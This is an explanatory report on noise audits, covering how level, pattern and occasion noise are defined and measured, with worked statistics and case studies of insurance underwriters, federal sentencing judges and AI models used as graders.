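# Noise audits: how far professionals disagree when they assess the same risk

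## What noise in professional judgment is and how it is measured

Senior leaders at an investment firm had all of their analysts value the same company independently, using the firm's own methods. Each analyst received the same file, with the company's profit-and-loss account and cash-flow statement. On average, any two valuations differed by 44 percent. Olivier Sibony, who teaches strategy and decision making at HEC Paris, described the exercise in *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with him and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He said the firm's leaders had no idea that the gap would be so large.

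In a noise audit, several assessors independently judge identical cases, and someone measures how far they disagree. An assessor is any professional whose judgment of a case is recorded, such as an underwriter, a judge, a fingerprint examiner or a reviewer of AI systems. Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the term "noise audit" widely known with their 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*. Most of the statistics used in noise audits come from educational and psychological testing, where researchers had studied disagreement between examiners for decades. The terms used in that field do not always match those used in noise audits.

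Assessors must make their judgments before hearing one another's. Sibony gives the example of a meeting about next year's inflation. Three people who write down their forecasts privately will give quite different numbers, but if the boss speaks first, the other two will move towards her figure. Kahneman thought that case conferences, where colleagues meet to discuss a problem, would be ideal for an audit. He believed organisations usually waste the chance because one person prepares the case, which gives everyone else a focus for agreement.

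### Noise, bias and the three components

Noise is unwanted variation among judgments of the same case. Sibony stresses the word "unwanted". If two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, at least one is wrong, and the patient gains nothing from the disagreement. Other disagreements are harder to call errors.

Bias is how far a set of judgments errs, on average, in one direction, and noise is how much the judgments differ from one another. Sibony illustrates the difference with guesses about how long a kitchen renovation will take. Everybody guesses too low, and the average shortfall is the bias. The guesses also vary, although they all concern the same kitchen, and that variation is the noise.

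Noise can be measured without knowing the right answer, but bias cannot. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain this with a shooting range in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from their book. The front of a target shows whether the shots cluster and whether they cluster on the bull's-eye. The back has no bull's-eye, so it shows only how scattered the shots are. The method therefore suits assessments of risk, where the true answer may arrive years later or never. However, ten assessors who all make the same mistake have zero noise. As *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* notes in discussing the book, inconsistency implies that there is error somewhere, but consistency does not imply that there is none.

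The word "bias" causes confusion here because people also apply it to individuals. Vasant Dhar, a New York University professor who reviewed *Noise* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, illustrates bias with one judge who grants parole in 5 percent of cases and another who grants it in 95 percent of the same cases. Each judge may well be biased, but for the parole system as a whole the difference between them is noise, since a prisoner's chances depend on who hears the case. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), which applies the book's scheme to radiation oncology, gives the general rule that a psychological bias shared by all assessors adds to statistical bias, while one that differs from person to person adds to noise.

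System noise is the total variation in judgments of the same case among the assessors who could have been assigned to it, averaged over cases. It has three components.

Level noise occurs when some assessors are harsher or more lenient than others across all cases. In *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), a Regulatory Review interview about public benefits and asylum, Sunstein imagines a Judge Smith who is strict with everyone and a Judge Jones who is much more lenient. The equivalent in Wahid and colleagues' field is an oncologist who consistently draws larger target volumes around tumours than another oncologist does.

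Pattern noise arises when assessors consistently rank or weight cases differently, apart from any difference in their overall harshness. In Sunstein's example, Judge Williams is reluctant to give benefits to people who claim depression or anxiety but not to people who claim chronic pain, and Judge Johnson has the opposite tendency. Even if their overall grant rates were identical, a claimant with depression would do much better before Johnson.

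Occasion noise is the variation in one assessor's judgments of the same case at different times. Kahneman and colleagues cite software developers who estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, with estimates that differed by 71 percent on average.

*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented doctor to show the difference between pattern noise and occasion noise. The doctor once missed a serious diagnosis in a farmer, and ever since he has sent every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray examination of the arteries. This is pattern noise, because he does it consistently and another doctor would not. Running late at the end of a clinic, the same doctor tells another patient with chest pain that it is only a muscle strain. He might have sent that patient for an angiogram if he had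 seen them first thing in the morning, and that difference is occasion noise.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count occasion noise as part of pattern noise and call the lasting part "stable pattern noise". This report uses "pattern noise" for the lasting part alone, because it and occasion noise have different remedies and need different studies to detect them. Anyone comparing figures from the book and from work that follows it therefore needs to check which definition they use. Some authors also define the terms loosely. Dlugos and colleagues equate level noise with agreement between raters and pattern noise with one rater's consistency over time, but consistency over time matches only occasion noise. Judge Williams could decide every file identically on a second reading and still have a different pattern from Judge Johnson. The table of definitions in the same paper gives a better description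 of pattern noise, as an interaction between judge and case.

### The model behind the components

The arithmetic for measuring noise comes from generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing. Shavelson and Webb, in their review *Generalizability Theory*, call it a theory of the "multifaceted" errors of a behavioural measurement and trace it to a 1963 article by Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser. The same three, with Harinder Nanda, published the full treatment in 1972. Older test theory combined all error into one term. Generalizability theory, as *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* explains, estimates several sources of error in a single analysis, such as the person who does the rating and the day on which it happens.

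For a noise audit the model has four terms:

judgment = case value + level + pattern + occasion

- The case value is the average judgment that the case would receive from all the assessors who might have been given it, over many occasions. It need not be the correct answer.
- The level is how far this assessor's judgments lie above or below everyone's average, taken over all cases.
- The pattern is how far this assessor lastingly departs, on this case, from what the case value and the level together would predict.
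- The occasion term is how far this particular reading departs from the assessor's own average for the case.

Models in the testing literature often have more terms. *Reducing Attenuation Bias in Regression Analyses Involving Rating Scale Data* models raters' scores of teachers' skills at several points in time. The teachers may change between visits, so the model has a term for the time-point and one for each pairing of teacher, rater and time. A case file in an audit does not change between readings, so the occasion term can include everything that involves time, whether it is a bad mood that lowers a whole day's scores or a lapse over a single file.

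The variance of a quantity is the average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. In general the variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of terms. In this model the covariances are zero, and that follows from the definitions; it is no empirical claim about how people think. Take level and pattern. An assessor's pattern terms must average to zero across the cases, because the level has already absorbed whatever they had in common. Multiply each pattern term by that assessor's level, average over all the cases, and the result is zero as well. Occasion terms average to zero around the assessor's own mean for each case, so they drop out in the same way. Hence, for judgments of the same case averaged over cases:

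system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Each noise term in this formula is a standard deviation, in the same units as the judgment, and its square is a variance. Wahid and colleagues show only level noise and pattern noise on the right side of the formula because they follow the book in counting occasion noise as part of pattern noise.

A similar identity links noise to error. Suppose a case has a true value. The error of any one judgment splits into two steps:

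judgment − true value = (judgment − average judgment) + (average judgment − true value)

The second bracket is the bias, and it is the same for every judgment of the case. Now square both sides and average over the judgments. The first bracket, squared and averaged, is the noise variance, and the second gives the square of the bias. There is also a cross term, twice the bias multiplied by the average of the first bracket, but deviations from an average always average to zero, so the cross term vanishes. What remains is:

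mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Dhar pictures total error as the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose two short sides are bias and noise. In his example, two offenders should each get five years in prison, but one gets three and the other gets seven. The errors are −2 and +2, so the bias is zero and the mean squared error is 4, all of it noise. If both had received seven years, the noise would be zero, the bias 2, and the mean squared error again 4. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, states that bias and noise contribute to overall error "in exactly the same manner". That holds if squared error is the right measure of the harm errors do, which is debatable.

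The identity needs more care with several cases than popular accounts give it. Mean squared error over a set of cases equals system noise squared plus the average of the squared errors that assessors share on each case. If assessors share an error on one case and the opposite error on another, their bias over the two cases is zero, and comparing the assessors with each other will not reveal these errors.

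### An invented example

Three assessors, A, B and C, score three cases for risk on a scale from 0 to 100. Each assessor scores every case twice, with one score 2 points above the figure in the table and the other 2 points below it.

| Assessor | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Assessor's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 40 | 54 | 44 |
| B | 36 | 50 | 64 | 50 |
| C | 46 | 60 | 62 | 56 |
| Case average | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

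The first calculation is for level, the differences between the professionals' average scores. A's average is 6 points below the overall average of 50, B's is equal to it, and C's is 6 points above it, so the variance is (36 + 0 + 36) / 3 = 24.

Pattern noise is the variation in scores that the case average and the assessor's overall level don't predict. Case 1 averages 40 and A scores 6 points below average overall, so A's predicted score is 34. A gave 38, so A's pattern term for case 1 is +4. Across the three cases, A's pattern terms are +4, −4 and 0, B's are −4, 0 and +4, and C's are 0, +4 and −4. The squares of these nine terms sum to 96, so the variance is 96 / 9, or 10.7. Because of these terms, A scores case 1 higher than B does, despite being the most lenient of the three overall.

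Every reading lies 2 points from the assessor's own average for the case, so the occasion variance is 4. The three variances add up to 38.7, and the system noise is the square root of that sum, about 6.2 points.

Calculating the noise case by case gives the same total. The assessors' judgments spread over 20 points on case 2 but only 10 on each of the others. The variances within the cases are 18.7, 66.7 and 18.7. Their average is 34.7, which equals 24 plus 10.7, and occasion noise adds the remaining 4. Assessors can therefore disagree much more on one case than a single figure for system noise suggests.

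The variances of the three components add up to the variance of system noise, so the larger components account for most of it. The components' standard deviations are 4.9, 3.3 and 2.0 points, which sum to 10.2, but system noise is only 6.2 points. If A, B and C stopped wavering between readings, it would fall only to 5.9. If they instead agreed on an overall level but kept their patterns and their wavering, it would fall to 3.8. The proportions in this example are arbitrary. Level noise is the largest component here, but Dhar reports the book's view that pattern noise, in its wider sense, is usually much larger than level noise.

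Suppose the true values are 45, 50 and 55. The assessors' shared errors are then −5, 0 and +5, so they have no overall bias, but as a group they exaggerate the differences between cases. The squared shared errors average 16.7, and mean squared error is 16.7 + 38.7, or 55.3. An audit would measure the 38.7 but not the 16.7.

These variances are calculated as if A, B and C were everyone who might get a case and their two readings were the only ones possible. Real audits usually sample a few assessors from a larger pool, and a small sample tends to understate the pool's spread. The usual correction, the expected-mean-squares method, averages squared deviations by dividing by one less than the number of assessors or readings, then subtracts from each component the part that the smaller ones contributed. Applied to the same table, it gives 28 for level, 20 for pattern and 8 for occasion, which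 makes system noise 7.5 points for the larger pool. The correction nearly doubles the pattern estimate, which suggests that three people can establish little about a profession.

Published audits sometimes use the same term for different quantities. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, arranged human answers to commonsense questions in a table of judges by cases like the one above. Their level noise is the standard deviation of the row averages, as it is here. But their system noise is the standard deviation of all the entries in the table, so it includes real differences between the cases. For the table above, it would be 10.1 points, compared with 5.9 after removing the case differences (leaving occasion noise aside in both).

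Kejriwal and colleagues noticed a related problem in their first measure of pattern noise, the standard deviation of the case averages. If all annotators agree that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, this measure is 0.49 when it should be zero. They therefore added a second measure, which is how much the standard deviation of the answers within each case varies from case to case. It is zero when annotators agree perfectly, but also when they disagree by the same amount on every case, so neither measure corresponds to pattern noise as defined here.

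### Statistics of agreement

Researchers rarely report the components of noise directly. They report one of a few summary statistics, and the choice of statistic can make the same assessors look consistent or very inconsistent.

Relative difference is the gap between two judgments divided by their average. On case 2, A's 40 and C's 60 differ by 20 points around an average of 50, a relative difference of 40 percent. Over all nine pairs in the table, the mean and the median are both about 18 percent. The measure is easy to explain to an executive, and it can be used to compare disagreement over premiums in dollars with disagreement over prison sentences in months. The investment firm's 44 percent and the result of the insurance audit in strategy+business's *How noisy is your company* are both figures of this general type.

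The relative difference between two estimates, which is their difference divided by their average, is an awkward measure for risk because it depends on where zero lies. If two experts put the chance of an accident at 1 percent and 3 percent, their relative difference is 100 percent. If they instead give the chance of no accident, the same judgments become 99 percent and 97 percent, and the relative difference is about 2 percent.

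The average gap between two people's judgments can also be converted into a standard deviation if the judgments are roughly normally distributed (bell-shaped). The difference between two independent draws from a normal distribution has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single draw. The average size of a normal quantity centred on zero, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Multiplying these factors gives an average gap between two random assessors of 2/√π, or about 1.13, standard deviations. In a large pool with system noise of 6.2 points, two randomly chosen assessors would differ by about 7.0 points on average. Conversely, an average gap of 44 percent between analysts corresponds to a standard deviation of about 39 percent of the typical valuation. The factor is only a rough guide for money amounts and prison terms, which often have a long upper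 tail.

Reliability is the share of all variance in single judgments that comes from real differences between cases, from 0 to 1:

reliability = case variance / (case variance + system noise²)

The case averages of 40, 50 and 60 have a variance of 66.7, so reliability in the example is 66.7 / (66.7 + 38.7), or 0.63. Sibony summarizes research on performance reviews as showing that about a quarter of a rating relates to the employee's actual performance, which is a reliability of about 0.25.

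If A, B and C instead assess three cases that resemble each other more, with averages of 48, 50 and 52, and their levels, patterns and wavering stay the same, the case variance drops to 2.7 and reliability to 0.06. The assessors are no noisier than before, and two of them still differ by the same number of points. Reliability drops because the cases now differ much less.

A reliability coefficient can be low because the cases are too similar. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports ratings of a set of AI models on several dimensions. The coefficient fell below 0.80 on only one of them, safety calibration, where it was 0.60. The paper's explanation is that nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, not that the raters disagreed unusually. Conversely, a study that mixes trivial cases with very serious ones can produce a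 high coefficient even if assessors disagree widely on the cases in between. A reliability coefficient is therefore weak evidence of either high or low noise unless the spread of the cases is reported with it.

The coefficient also has two versions. The one in that study of AI models leaves level noise out of the denominator, on the reasoning that a rater who is equally harsh on every case does not change the ranking. In the invented example, this version gives 66.7 / (66.7 + 14.7), or 0.82, compared with 0.63 when level noise is included. The higher figure applies when picking the riskiest of three cases. If the decision is whether a case passes a fixed threshold, level noise matters in full, so the lower figure applies.

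Correlation also misses differences in severity between raters. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve AI models grade 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All twelve correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so anyone who looked only at correlations would have thought them interchangeable. But their average severity differed by up to 219 points, so a pass mark anywhere in the middle of the scale would have been considerably harder to reach with some models than with others.

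When the judgments are categories, such as "match" or "no match", the usual statistic is kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two assessors would agree if each gave ratings at random but in his or her usual proportions. If two reviewers agree on 85 percent of files and each passes half, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. If each passes 90 percent of files, chance agreement rises to 82 percent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the same 85 percent yields a kappa of only 0.17. So kappa falls when the cases are alike, just as reliability does. For ordered grades, a weighted version of kappa counts each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades, which makes it behave much like a reliability coefficient.

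Forensic scientists separate repeatability, an assessor's agreement with their own earlier decision, from reproducibility, the agreement between different assessors. Only occasion noise lowers repeatability, while all three components of noise can lower reproducibility. *The Coin Flip Judge? (2026)* measured repeatability for two AI models that scored answers to 29 questions over 50 trials. One was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Differences between the questions accounted for 55.3 percent of the variance in scores, and the other 44.7 percent came from the models giving different scores to the same answer. A fixed formula gives the same judgment as long as nobody changes it, as Sibony says of algorithms in the McKinsey interview, but AI models that sample their answers at random can give different judgments without being changed.

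Averaging repeated readings does not reduce the other two components. If A read case 2 a hundred times and averaged the results, the occasion noise would almost disappear and the score would be very close to 40, ten points below the case average. Sunkavalli found this with the essay graders. One or two readings gave a score that a grader would reproduce well, but on most of the essay sets, averaging more readings did not make the score as accurate as a second trained human's.

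### Which design reveals which component

How much of the model an auditor can fill in depends on who judged what, and how often.

| Design | What the auditor has | What it can separate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single readings | Every assessor judges every case once | Level noise, and a residual of pattern and occasion noise together | Cannot split the residual |
| Repeat readings | Every assessor judges every case at least twice | Level, pattern and occasion noise | Assessors may remember their first answer |
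| Court records | Each real case goes to one judge, more or less at random | Level noise; pattern noise only between broad types of case | No two judges decide the same case |
| Duplicate assessments | Two or more professionals assess the same real case | System noise as a whole; level noise if the same assessors recur often | Assessors may have different information, or know each other's view |

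Single readings are the most common design because professionals' time is expensive. The row averages give the level noise, and everything else is residual. No statistical method can divide the residual into the part an assessor would repeat tomorrow and the part they would not, because both look the same in a single score. Collecting more single readings does not help. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analysed 14,400 scores from automated essay grading, one for each combination of writer, task and two parts of the scoring software, and still could not separate the highest-order interaction from pure error. An auditor with single readings from A, B and C would estimate level noise at about 24 and the residual at 14.7. With only three cases, some of the residual would also enter the row averages and slightly inflate the level estimate.

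Repeat readings let the auditor separate occasion noise from the rest of the residual. If only one assessor repeats, the auditor learns only about that person's occasion noise, so the full design needs several assessors and at least two readings of each case by each of them. Sunkavalli's study has this form, with three readings of every essay by every model. This is easy to arrange with software but very hard with people, because they remember their earlier judgments. Dhar graded 120 student projects twice after reading the book, and assumed that with so many he would not recall his first marks. Assessors who do recall their first marks will tend to repeat them, and the audit will then understate occasion noise.

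Dlugos and colleagues describe a study in which surgeons considered the same 19 test cases on separate occasions. On 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the responses changed, and on one, more than 40 percent did. The surgeons also disagreed with each other. More than 90 percent of them gave the same answer on only 5 of the 19 cases.

Court records contain thousands of real decisions, but only one judge decides each case, which statisticians call a nested design. *Measuring medical students' professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum* had the same limitation. Different tutors rated the students on each occasion, so the study could not estimate how particular tutors responded to particular students. If a court allocates cases at random, every judge's caseload is similar on average, and large differences between grant rates must be level noise once one allows for chance. An auditor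 can measure some pattern noise by comparing judges within types of case, such as depression and chronic pain in Sunstein's example. This comparison misses disagreement within a type, because two judges who each grant half the claims might pick opposite halves and their records would look the same. Court records therefore set a lower bound on system noise.

Duplicate assessments arise when two professionals by chance assess the same real case, or when an organisation commissions a second opinion. Half the average squared difference between the two judgments estimates the system noise variance, provided that the assessors worked independently and are typical of the pool. Separating level noise from the residual requires the same assessors to judge many cases, which rarely happens outside large organisations. The cases and stakes are real, but conditions are less controlled than in a noise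 audit. If one assessor saw a document that the other did not, part of the gap reflects different evidence, and counting it as noise would overstate the problem. The gap will understate the noise if the second assessor read the first one's report before starting.

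## Constructed cases: insurance underwriters and sentencing judges

### An insurer's underwriters and claims adjusters

Kahneman traced his interest in noise to an audit at a large insurance company. The company's underwriters quote premiums for risks such as fraud or rogue trading at a bank, and its claims adjusters forecast what a claim will eventually cost. New cases in both jobs go to whoever is available. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recount in *Noise* that the executives accepted some inconsistency as inevitable but doubted it could be a substantial problem.

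The executives wrote the cases themselves, describing in detail risks and claims like those their staff handled every day. Forty-eight underwriters made 86 judgments and 68 adjusters made 113. They had half a day away from their normal work, worked independently, and did not know that the study was about disagreement.

The audit compared pairs of people who had judged the same case and expressed the difference between their judgments as a percentage of the pair's average. The median difference was 55 percent for underwriters and 43 percent for adjusters. For example, two underwriters differ by 55 percent if one quotes $9,500 for a policy and the other quotes $16,700, a gap of $7,200 around an average of $13,100.

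Most of the company's executives had guessed 10 percent or less, which would make the two quotes $9,500 and $10,500. Kahneman and colleagues also put the question to 828 chief executives and senior managers from various industries. Their median and most common answer was 10 percent, and the second most common was 15 percent. After seeing the results, one senior executive at the insurer estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, counting customers lost to high quotes and losses on underpriced policies. Nobody could check this estimate because nobody knew the right premium for any of the cases.

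If the quotes for a case are roughly normally distributed, half of all pairs differ by less than 0.95 standard deviations, so a median difference of 55 percent implies a standard deviation of about 58 percent of the typical premium. (The average difference is larger, at 1.13 standard deviations, because a few very large gaps pull it up.) Using the ratio of the two premiums, which suits amounts of money better, gives almost the same answer. The adjusters' standard deviation is about 45 percent, and the executives' guess of a 10 percent difference implies a standard deviation of about 10 percent.

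In a 2018 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman said that with this much disagreement the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time" as far as assessing risk was concerned. The audit does not establish this, because how informative a quote is also depends on how much the risks themselves differ. The reliability of a single quote is 0.9 if typical premiums vary from risk to risk with a standard deviation three times that of the noise, but only 0.1 if that standard deviation is a third of the noise's. Four to six cases per group are too few to show which is closer to the truth.

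Nobody has published the data, and accounts of the audit disagree on details. The main text of *Noise* gives each group five cases, but the book's notes give the underwriters four and the adjusters six. Each person was supposed to judge two or three cases, but the 48 underwriters returned only 86 judgments, so some must have returned only one. In the Cowen interview, Kahneman recalled 50 people and a difference of 50 percent for underwriting and about 58 percent for claims, which reverses the order of the two groups. Insurance Thought Leadership, a trade publication, dates the audit to 2015 and describes the executives' 10 percent as the expected gap between the high and low prices. The gap between the highest and lowest of some twenty quotes will be much larger than the gap between two quotes picked at random. strategy+business calls the adjusters' figures payouts, although the adjusters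 were forecasting costs.

In every version, the disagreement is at least four times what the executives expected. But the 55 percent figure comes from a handful of cases at one company. With fewer than two judgments per person, it is also hard to tell an underwriter who consistently charges high premiums from one who priced a single case oddly.

Senior managers at an asset management firm heard about these results and ran their own exploratory audit. Forty-two experienced investors estimated the fair value of one stock from a one-page description of the business, with simplified accounts for the past three years and projections for the next two. The median relative difference was 41 percent. This is probably the exercise Sibony described to McKinsey, for which he gave an average difference of 44 percent.

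### Fifty judges and twenty real files

The evidence on sentencing judges is older but much easier to check, because the researchers printed their figures. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes an experiment that federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont ran on themselves. All 43 active judges took part, along with seven semi-retired "senior" judges.

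Over six weeks each judge received up to thirty presentence reports, the files that probation officers write about a crime and the person convicted of it. The first twenty were real files with names, places and dates altered. Each came from a different category of crime, and those categories covered 73 percent of the defendants sentenced in the circuit the year before. The researchers had asked chief probation officers for cases that a judge would not find unusual. Judges skipped any defendant they had sentenced in court.

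The table gives the range for six of the cases, leaving out fines and any supervision after prison.

| Case | Least severe | Median | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate lending and tax offences | 3 years' prison | 10 years' prison | 20 years' prison |
| Bank robbery | 5 years' prison | 10 years' prison | 18 years' prison |
| Sale of heroin | 1 year's prison | 5 years' prison | 10 years' prison |
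| Theft from an interstate shipment | 4 years' probation | 3 years' prison | 7½ years' prison |
| Income tax offences | 3 months' prison | 1 year's prison | 3 years' prison |
| Transporting stolen securities | 1 year's probation | 3 years' probation | 3 years' prison |

A range can exaggerate disagreement because it depends on the two most extreme judges out of almost fifty, but the disagreement here goes well beyond a few outliers. Of the 48 judges who sentenced the bank robber, 16 chose ten years, 10 chose fifteen and 7 chose five. The median relative difference across all pairs of these judges is 40 percent, close to the figure for the insurer's adjusters, and the standard deviation of their sentences is 3.6 years. In the extortion case, the median difference is also 40 percent and the standard deviation is about 4 years.

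In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. They still disagreed in 12 cases after Partridge and Eldridge excluded the five most severe and five least severe sentences. Disagreement about whether to imprison someone matters more than disagreement about the number of years, because parole boards could even out some of the differences between long sentences but could do nothing for someone who went to prison when another judge would have given probation. In the extortion case, for example, the sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years, but the time before the offender could apply for parole ranged from 1 year to 6 years 8 months.

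Geography and experience explained little of the disagreement. Judges in the Eastern District of New York were somewhat more severe than the rest, but sentences differed far more within each district than between districts. The 32 judges with more than five years on the bench disagreed with one another about as much as the 18 newer judges did.

Partridge and Eldridge also asked whether the disagreement came from a division between harsh and lenient judges, which would be level noise. They ranked the judges from most to least severe in each of thirteen cases, then averaged each judge's ranks. Twenty-nine of the fifty judges had an average within three places of the middle. But twenty-six of them were among the ten most severe judges in at least one case and among the ten least severe in at least one other. One judge gave the second most severe sentence in one case and the least severe in another.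 Only two judges were consistently severe and one was consistently lenient.

The published ranks allow a rough estimate of level noise. If no judge leaned towards harsher or lighter sentences overall, the judges' average ranks over the thirteen cases would have a standard deviation of about 4 places by chance, but the actual figure is 6.1. The excess implies that level noise accounts for about a tenth of the variance in ranks and the residual for the rest.

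### Sixteen short cases and 208 judges

Five years later, researchers working for the US Department of Justice tried a different design. They interviewed 264 active federal trial judges across the country to inform a proposed commission on sentencing guidelines (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, *Sentence Decisionmaking*, 1981). Their main analysis covers 208 of the judges.

Each of the sixteen cases in this study was a card listing seven facts. One card described a bank robber aged 18 to 24 with no criminal record, who followed the lead of others in a robbery that yielded less than $1,000 and left a victim seriously injured, and who pleaded guilty. Half of the cases were robberies and half were frauds. Each of the other six facts also took one of two opposite values, such as either no previous arrests or twelve arrests and four convictions, and the researchers balanced the combinations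 so that they could estimate the effect of each fact separately. Judges could impose any mixture of prison, supervision and fines, and they stated how much prison time the offender should actually serve. The average prison term was seven years.

Every judge sentenced every case once, so the data are enough to estimate level noise and a residual. Clancy and colleagues published the mean squares needed for these estimates. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of independent comparisons in it, measured here in squared years.

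| Source of variation | Mean square | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,316 | residual² + 208 × case variance |
| Judges | 116 | residual² + 16 × level noise² |
| Residual | 12 | residual² |

The residual appears in all three rows because some of it enters the averages for cases and judges. Subtracting it gives:

- level noise² = (116 − 12) / 16 = 6.5, so level noise is about 2.5 years
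- residual² = 12, so the residual is about 3.5 years
- system noise² = 6.5 + 12 = 18.5, so system noise is about 4.3 years
- case variance = (3,316 − 12) / 208 = 15.9
- reliability = 15.9 / (15.9 + 18.5) = 0.46

The sentences averaged seven years, and the choice of judge produced a standard deviation of 4.3 years. If sentences were roughly normally distributed, two randomly chosen judges would differ by nearly five years on average in the same case. Slightly less than half of the variance in individual sentences came from differences between the cases, even though the researchers chose facts at opposite extremes. Reliability would probably have been lower with more ordinary cases.

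Judges agreed less on the other parts of the sentence. The facts of the case accounted for 4 percent of the variance in fines and 1 percent of the variance in periods of supervision. In decisions on whether to imprison, the case facts accounted for 37 percent of the variance, judges' general severity for 10 percent, and the interactions for the remaining 53 percent. Clancy and colleagues call the disparity in these decisions modest because general severity accounted for so little, but much of the variance in the interactions is also disagreement.

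### The smaller figure in *Noise*

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein calculate system noise of 3.4 years from the same survey, with level noise and pattern noise of about 2.4 years each. Their figure differs from 4.3 years because of one step in their calculation, which they set out in a note.

They begin with the variance of the sixteen average sentences, which is 15 and differs from the 15.9 above only because of a small difference in the averaging. They take this variance to be 56 percent of the total, which makes the total 26.8. Subtracting the 15 leaves 11.8 for noise, and the square root of that is 3.4.

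The 56 percent is the sum of the 45 percent of variance that Clancy and colleagues attribute to the characteristics of the case and 11 percent for interactions between those characteristics. For instance, pleading guilty reduced the average sentence for accomplices but not for ringleaders. Kahneman and colleagues reason correctly that such effects are real differences between cases and should not count as noise, but the 45 percent already includes them.

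The published figures show this in two ways. First, the sum of squares for cases is 49,735, which is fifteen times the mean square of 3,316. Sixteen cases have fifteen independent differences among them, so this sum already includes all the differences between the case averages. Second, if the variance of the case averages is 15, multiplying it by the 3,328 sentences (208 judges times 16 cases) gives a sum of squares of 49,920, almost exactly the table's figure for cases alone. Replacing 56 percent with 45 percent in the book's calculation gives 4.3 years.

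The mistake is easy to make because the 1981 table labels the case row "main effects" and puts interactions between case characteristics in the row below, together with the judges' individual reactions. Level noise and pattern noise are about equal in the book, but with the corrected figures the residual variance is almost twice the variance from level noise.

Next Big Idea Club's summary also slightly misstates the difference between two randomly chosen judges, giving it as 3.5 years. That figure is close to the book's standard deviation, and the average difference between two judges would be larger.

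Both calculations assume that a harsh judge adds the same number of years to every sentence. Kahneman and colleagues think it more likely that a harsh judge adds the same percentage. If they are right, 4.3 years understates the disagreement over serious crimes and overstates the disagreement over minor ones.

### What the judges weighted differently

Each card combined a few known facts, so Clancy and colleagues could break down the residual. They measured how much of the variance in prison terms came from judges reacting differently to each fact.

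| Fact that judges weighted differently | Share of all variance in prison terms |
|---|---|
| Offence (robbery or fraud) | 11.7% |
| Criminal record | 4.8% |
| Amount of money | 2.3% |
| Age | 1.5% |
| Role in the crime | 1.5% |
| Guilty plea or trial | 1.0% |

Some of these percentages would appear even if judges had no patterns at all, because any wavering over individual cases affects all the comparisons. Sixteen cases allow fifteen independent comparisons per judge. The six in the table account for 22.8 percent of the variance. The other nine account for the rest of the residual, roughly 11 percent of the variance, or about 1.2 percent each. Compared with that 1.2 percent, the disagreement about robbery and fraud is very large and the disagreement about criminal records is clear. The amount of money has a smaller effect, and the effects of the last three facts are hardly distinguishable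 from wavering.

The judges therefore disagreed mainly about how bad bank robbery is compared with fraud. One judge would give robbers much longer terms than fraudsters, while another would treat them more alike. This is pattern noise, which Sunstein illustrated with imaginary benefits judges. A judge who is hard on robbers across eight cards is unlikely to have made eight unrelated mistakes, but only a second interview could show whether he would still be hard on them a month later.

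The judges also had different aims. After the sentencing exercise, interviewers asked each judge about the main purpose of the sentence in four of the cases. A majority named the same purpose in only four of the sixteen cases. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets usually gave the longest prison terms, and those who wanted to rehabilitate him usually gave the shortest. As Clancy and colleagues point out, the judges named these purposes after choosing the sentences, so some of the stated aims may be justifications.

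General attitudes also predicted level noise. In a subsample of 116 judges, views about punishment, political ideology and region together accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in average prison terms. Southern judges and judges who cared more about incapacitation were harsher, while self-described liberals were more lenient. The researchers chose their predictors by a stepwise procedure, which keeps the variables that fit best and so tends to overstate how well they would predict a new group of judges. Still, these results suggest that carelessness alone does not explain the disagreement.

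### Do thin, hypothetical cases distort the result?

A judge in a courtroom sentences a real person and knows far more than the seven facts given in the constructed cases. The missing information could inflate disagreement if judges fill the gaps with different assumptions, or hide it if they would weigh the omitted details differently.

Clancy and colleagues replied by citing earlier research in which people making sentencing and parole decisions relied on no more than about five factors, so extra facts would make little difference. They also asked the judges to rate the importance of each fact separately, and these ratings correlated strongly with the facts' effects on the sentences, in some cases above 0.9. Finally, they compared their results with a study of real federal sentences. In both the survey and the real robbery cases, the order of importance was criminal record, age, role and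 plea. In real fraud cases, age came last instead of second, which they attributed to the different ages of real offenders.

The second and third replies are weaker than they look. Agreement between two parts of one interview shows that the judges were answering seriously, but they might still decide differently in court. The comparison with real sentences shows that the cards captured the factors that affect the average sentence, but it provides little evidence of how much judges vary around that average, which is the quantity in dispute. Clancy and colleagues advise readers to treat their figures as indicators of disagreement, not as precise measures of disparity in real sentences.

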